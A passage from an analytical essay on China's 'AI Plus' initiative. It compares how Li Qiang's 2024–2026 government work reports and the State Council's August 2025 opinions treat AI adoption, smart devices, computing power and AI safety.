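AI Plus came under the first of the year's ten tasks, which was to modernise the industrial system and speed up the development of "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), Xi Jinping's 2023 phrase for growth driven by advanced technology. Li wanted innovation to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He divided the task into upgrading existing supply chains, fostering new industries, and developing the digital economy.

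The report covered AI in the third part. The second part listed hydrogen, new materials, innovative drugs, biomanufacturing, commercial spaceflight, quantum technology, life sciences and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft, but not AI. The report seems to treat AI mainly as a digital technology for other industries to use, much as Internet Plus had treated the internet. AI Plus had a prominent place under the first-listed task, but shared it with about a dozen other industries and programmes.

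Li Qiang did not say which industries AI Plus would cover, who would run it or when it would produce results. He promised to "formulate" (制定) policies for the digital economy as a whole, but did not promise a plan for AI Plus. Li Keqiang had used the same verb in 2015 for the Internet Plus action plan. Li Qiang also announced no money for AI Plus. He announced 1 trillion yuan of special treasury bonds for major national strategies and security projects, and 700 billion yuan of investment from the central budget, but did not set aside a share for AI.

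Analysts noticed the name immediately but could say little about what it meant. A day after the speech, Trivium China wrote in *Beijing teases new AI Plus initiative in Government Work Report* (2024) that it had not heard of AI Plus before, and treated the clause as a teaser for a policy still to come. In *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Xu and Castro called the initiative's content an open question. But they also concluded that integrating AI across all sectors of the economy was one of China's top priorities for the year. In the passage they quoted in support, the government promised to integrate "digital technology", a broader category than AI, into the economy. Their conclusion therefore went beyond the text, though they were right about where policy was going.

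To guess at the details of AI Plus, Xu and Castro looked at what delegates and political advisers proposed during the session. Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360 Group, wanted national open-source models. Lei Jun of Xiaomi wanted AI classes in schools, and the lawyer Zhang Yi wanted an AI law regulating algorithms according to risk. When the State Council explained AI Plus in 2025, it supported open-source models, AI education at every level and graded regulation. The method therefore worked fairly well, but this does not show that the proposals influenced the policy. All three ideas were popular by then, and the State Council did not adopt Zhang's AI law, promising only to advance legislation on AI.

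### 2025: models, phones and robots

The 2025 passage is longer and much more concrete. The table compares the two reports.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | "Launch" it (开展) | "Continue to advance" it (持续推进) |
| Research | Deepen research, development and application of big data and AI | No equivalent clause |
| Large models (大模型) | Not mentioned | Support their wide use |
| Smart products | Connected electric vehicles, in passages on new industries and consumption | Connected electric vehicles, AI phones and computers, intelligent robots and smart manufacturing equipment, in the AI Plus passage |
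| Future industries | Quantum technology and life sciences | Biomanufacturing, quantum technology, embodied AI (具身智能) and 6G |
| Computing power | Form a unified national system faster | Improve the distribution of computing resources across the country |

The official English translation of Li's report obscures the change of verb. The sentence begins "Under the AI Plus initiative" and does not indicate that the government was continuing the initiative from the year before.

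The main addition in the 2025 report is the products. Li grouped cars, phones, computers and robots together as "new-generation intelligent terminals" and wanted to combine digital technology with China's manufacturing strengths and large market. Of these products, only connected cars had appeared in the 2024 report.

Embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical body, appears earlier in the 2025 report, among the industries of the future. Li promised a mechanism to increase funding for these industries but gave no amount. Xinhua's *Futuristic buzzwords illustrate China's vision for people's well-being* (2025) gives humanoid robots as the typical example and also describes a six-legged robot that guides blind people. China Daily (2025) reported that "embodied AI" and "large-scale AI models" were appearing for the first time, and neither term is in the Chinese text of 2024. The Chinese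 terms do not contain the characters 人工智能, so they do not add to the 2025 count of three.

The emphasis of AI policy shifted towards practical use, but the government had never pursued technical breakthroughs alone. Li Keqiang's clauses of 2017 to 2019 all paired research with practical use. A Peking University newsletter on digital cities therefore overstated the change when it concluded in April 2025 that policy had moved from purely pursuing breakthroughs to putting AI to work in the real economy. The missing research clause partly supports that conclusion, but Li Qiang also promised more work on core and frontier technologies elsewhere in the 2025 report, without naming AI.

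AI Plus also moved from the first task to the second, because Li put domestic demand first that year. Consumer spending was weak, and the Party leadership had made the same switch at its economic conference three months earlier, so the change had little to do with AI. Within the paragraph on the digital economy, AI Plus moved up to first place.

The review section of the 2025 report mentions AI once, in a list of fields with new achievements, and does not mention AI Plus, the initiative Li had announced a year earlier. In March 2025, specialists were still asking what the government wanted, according to Yicai Global's *Experts Hail 'AI Plus' Potential, Call for Clearer Policies*.

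### Chen Changsheng's explanation

At a press briefing on the day of the speech, Chen Changsheng, a member of the drafting team and deputy director of the State Council Research Office, described three areas of work, according to CGTN's *China seizes AI breakthroughs to drive industry and household adoption* (2025). The government would support large models for specialised fields in manufacturing, farming and services. It would help companies bring smart cars, phones, computers and robots to market faster. It would also run large demonstrations of new uses, particularly in the low-altitude economy, education and healthcare. The report's own sentence on demonstrations does not mention AI, education or healthcare.

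Chen, who wanted wide adoption and fast improvement, also warned that too many "proprietary deployments" could fragment the market. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* translates the phrase more clearly as "private deployments". In a private deployment, an organisation runs its own copy of a model on its own servers instead of using a shared service. This can keep sensitive data inside the organisation, but if thousands of companies and offices each adapt their own copy, they duplicate work and developers learn less from how people use the models.

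He had good reason to raise this in March 2025. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had released its R1 model in January and let anyone download it, which made private deployments far easier. Dozens of state-owned enterprises had already partnered with DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global. China Daily reported that Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, remarked during the session that people who failed to mention DeepSeek would seem behind the times. Li did not mention the company, but its success probably helps explain why he promised to support large models. R1 came out late in the drafting, when the text could still be changed.

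Chen's warning about private deployments is not in the report, but it was a useful clue to policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* applies the same concern to government offices, discouraging haphazard adoption and urging lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them.

### From the December conferences to the August 2025 opinions

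Yicai Global credits Li Qiang with launching AI Plus in 2024, but Li presented the year's tasks as following the plans of the Central Economic Work Conference. The record mostly supports his account.

At the December 2023 conference, the Party leadership called for faster development of AI (加快推动人工智能发展) and put new quality productive forces under its first task, but it did not use the name AI Plus. In February 2024, the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies told them to start an "AI+" campaign (AI+专项行动). The name was therefore in official use about two weeks before Li's speech, although Trivium China had not come across it. Li extended it from state companies to the whole economy.

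Premier Li Qiang contributed less in 2025. At the Central Economic Work Conference in December 2024, the Party leadership had already told officials to carry out AI Plus and to run large demonstrations of new technologies, products and uses. The March report repeats both instructions, and the drafters' main addition was a list of smart products.

Besides passing on the Party's decision, the 2024 report gave the initiative a national name that provinces and ministries could use before anyone had defined it. Local governments were working on their own versions by March 2025, according to China Policy. The full title of the State Council's document of August 2025 refers to "deepening the implementation" of AI Plus, which implies that implementation had already begun. The best description is probably that the Party decided to push AI in December 2023, Li named the national initiative in March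 2024, and the State Council supplied most of the content in August 2025.

The last step took more than seventeen months, compared with four for Internet Plus, perhaps partly because Li did not promise a plan. The technology was also changing quickly. A plan from the summer of 2024 would have predated DeepSeek's R1 and included little about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

The State Council dated its opinions August 21, 2025, and released them five days later. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Li's sentences on AI Plus had dealt only with industry and consumer products. The State Council also wanted AI to speed up scientific discovery, tutor students, assist doctors, handle government paperwork and provide companionship. In industry, it called for adding AI to existing companies and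 for developing "AI-native" ones, which build their products and operations around the technology from the start.

Part of the text comes directly from the March report. The State Council listed connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, and intelligent robots in the same order as Li had, then added smart home devices and wearables.

The opinions set goals for three dates:

- by 2027, more than 70 percent adoption of new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and similar applications, with AI widely integrated into the six fields
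- by 2030, more than 90 percent adoption, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth
- by 2035, a fully intelligent economy and society

The first two goals are hard to check because the State Council did not say what the percentages refer to. They could be shares of people, households, companies or devices sold. If phones with built-in AI assistants count, people replacing their old phones as usual could bring the country most of the way to 70 percent without any factory or hospital changing how it works.

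The policy is also vague about responsibility and money. The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordination and left other departments and regions to adapt the policy to their own conditions. In the Internet Plus guideline of 2015, by contrast, it had made four agencies responsible for the AI section alone. For AI Plus, the State Council promised more fiscal and financial support and a larger role for government purchasing, again without giving a sum. But it did commit to some things that outsiders can look for, such as rules that tolerate failed trials and national pilot bases where developers can test AI applications.

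### Safety and governance

Neither report mentions AI safety or AI governance. The closest passages in the 2024 report promise to strengthen internet and data security and to improve the rules for "emerging fields". In 2025 Li promised "safe and sound development" of emerging industries, but his examples were commercial spaceflight, the low-altitude economy and deep-sea technology. He also said the government would coordinate the use of new technology with people's moves between jobs (统筹好新技术应用和岗位转换). That passage, which does not name AI, is the closest either report comes to acknowledging that AI could put people out of work.

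Li's 2025 report covered the safety of school meals and takeaway food, so lack of space is a poor explanation for omitting AI safety. Officials were also aware of the subject. The generative AI rules of 2023 were in force throughout, and in July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety oversight (建立人工智能安全监管制度) in its decision on economic and political reform. Li praised that meeting at the start of his 2025 report and promised to carry out its decisions, but did not mention this one.

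Other officials addressed the risks within months. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and, in the session's official title, called for "healthy and orderly" development (健康有序发展) as well as a focus on application (Beijing Institute of Technology, 2025). China Policy's summary of Chen's March briefing also includes several points on international AI governance. These points are not in the work report. They may not be Chen's words either, because CGTN's account of the briefing does not include them.

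The reports contrast most clearly with the AI Plus opinions, because the State Council, on whose behalf Li delivered the reports, also issued the opinions. In them it named specific technical problems: models whose workings nobody can inspect, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and it promised to improve AI laws, ethical codes and security assessments. It also wanted to use AI to assess employment risks, and to steer innovation resources towards fields that create jobs. It kept the "inclusive and prudent" approach to regulation that Li Keqiang had announced for new industries in 2017.

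These are mostly aims without deadlines, and they take up far less of the document than the plans for spreading AI. But they were part of the policy, and the premier's reports did not mention them. The omission in March is better evidence of how the drafters used the report than of what the government thought about the dangers. When they wrote about AI, they used the report to list tasks for growth.

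### The March 2026 report

Li kept AI Plus in 2026, promising to "advance and expand" it, according to China Daily (2026). He also called for faster adoption of AI agents, large-scale commercial use in key sectors, and "new forms of smart economy". In an official explanation quoted on the World Internet Conference's website (2026), Chen said the government was proposing the last phrase for the first time, but the State Council had already used it in the opening paragraph of the August opinions (智能经济和智能社会新形态). An executive interviewed by China Electronics News for *业内人士纷纷表示：用好AI，做好产业* (2026) also singled out the report's plans for very large computing clusters. In the review section, Li said that industrial use of AI had gathered pace in 2025 and that Chinese models had led the development of open-source AI worldwide, but he gave no adoption rate. He did report a 28 percent rise in the output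 of industrial robots, though this measures how many robots China made, not how widely its factories used AI.
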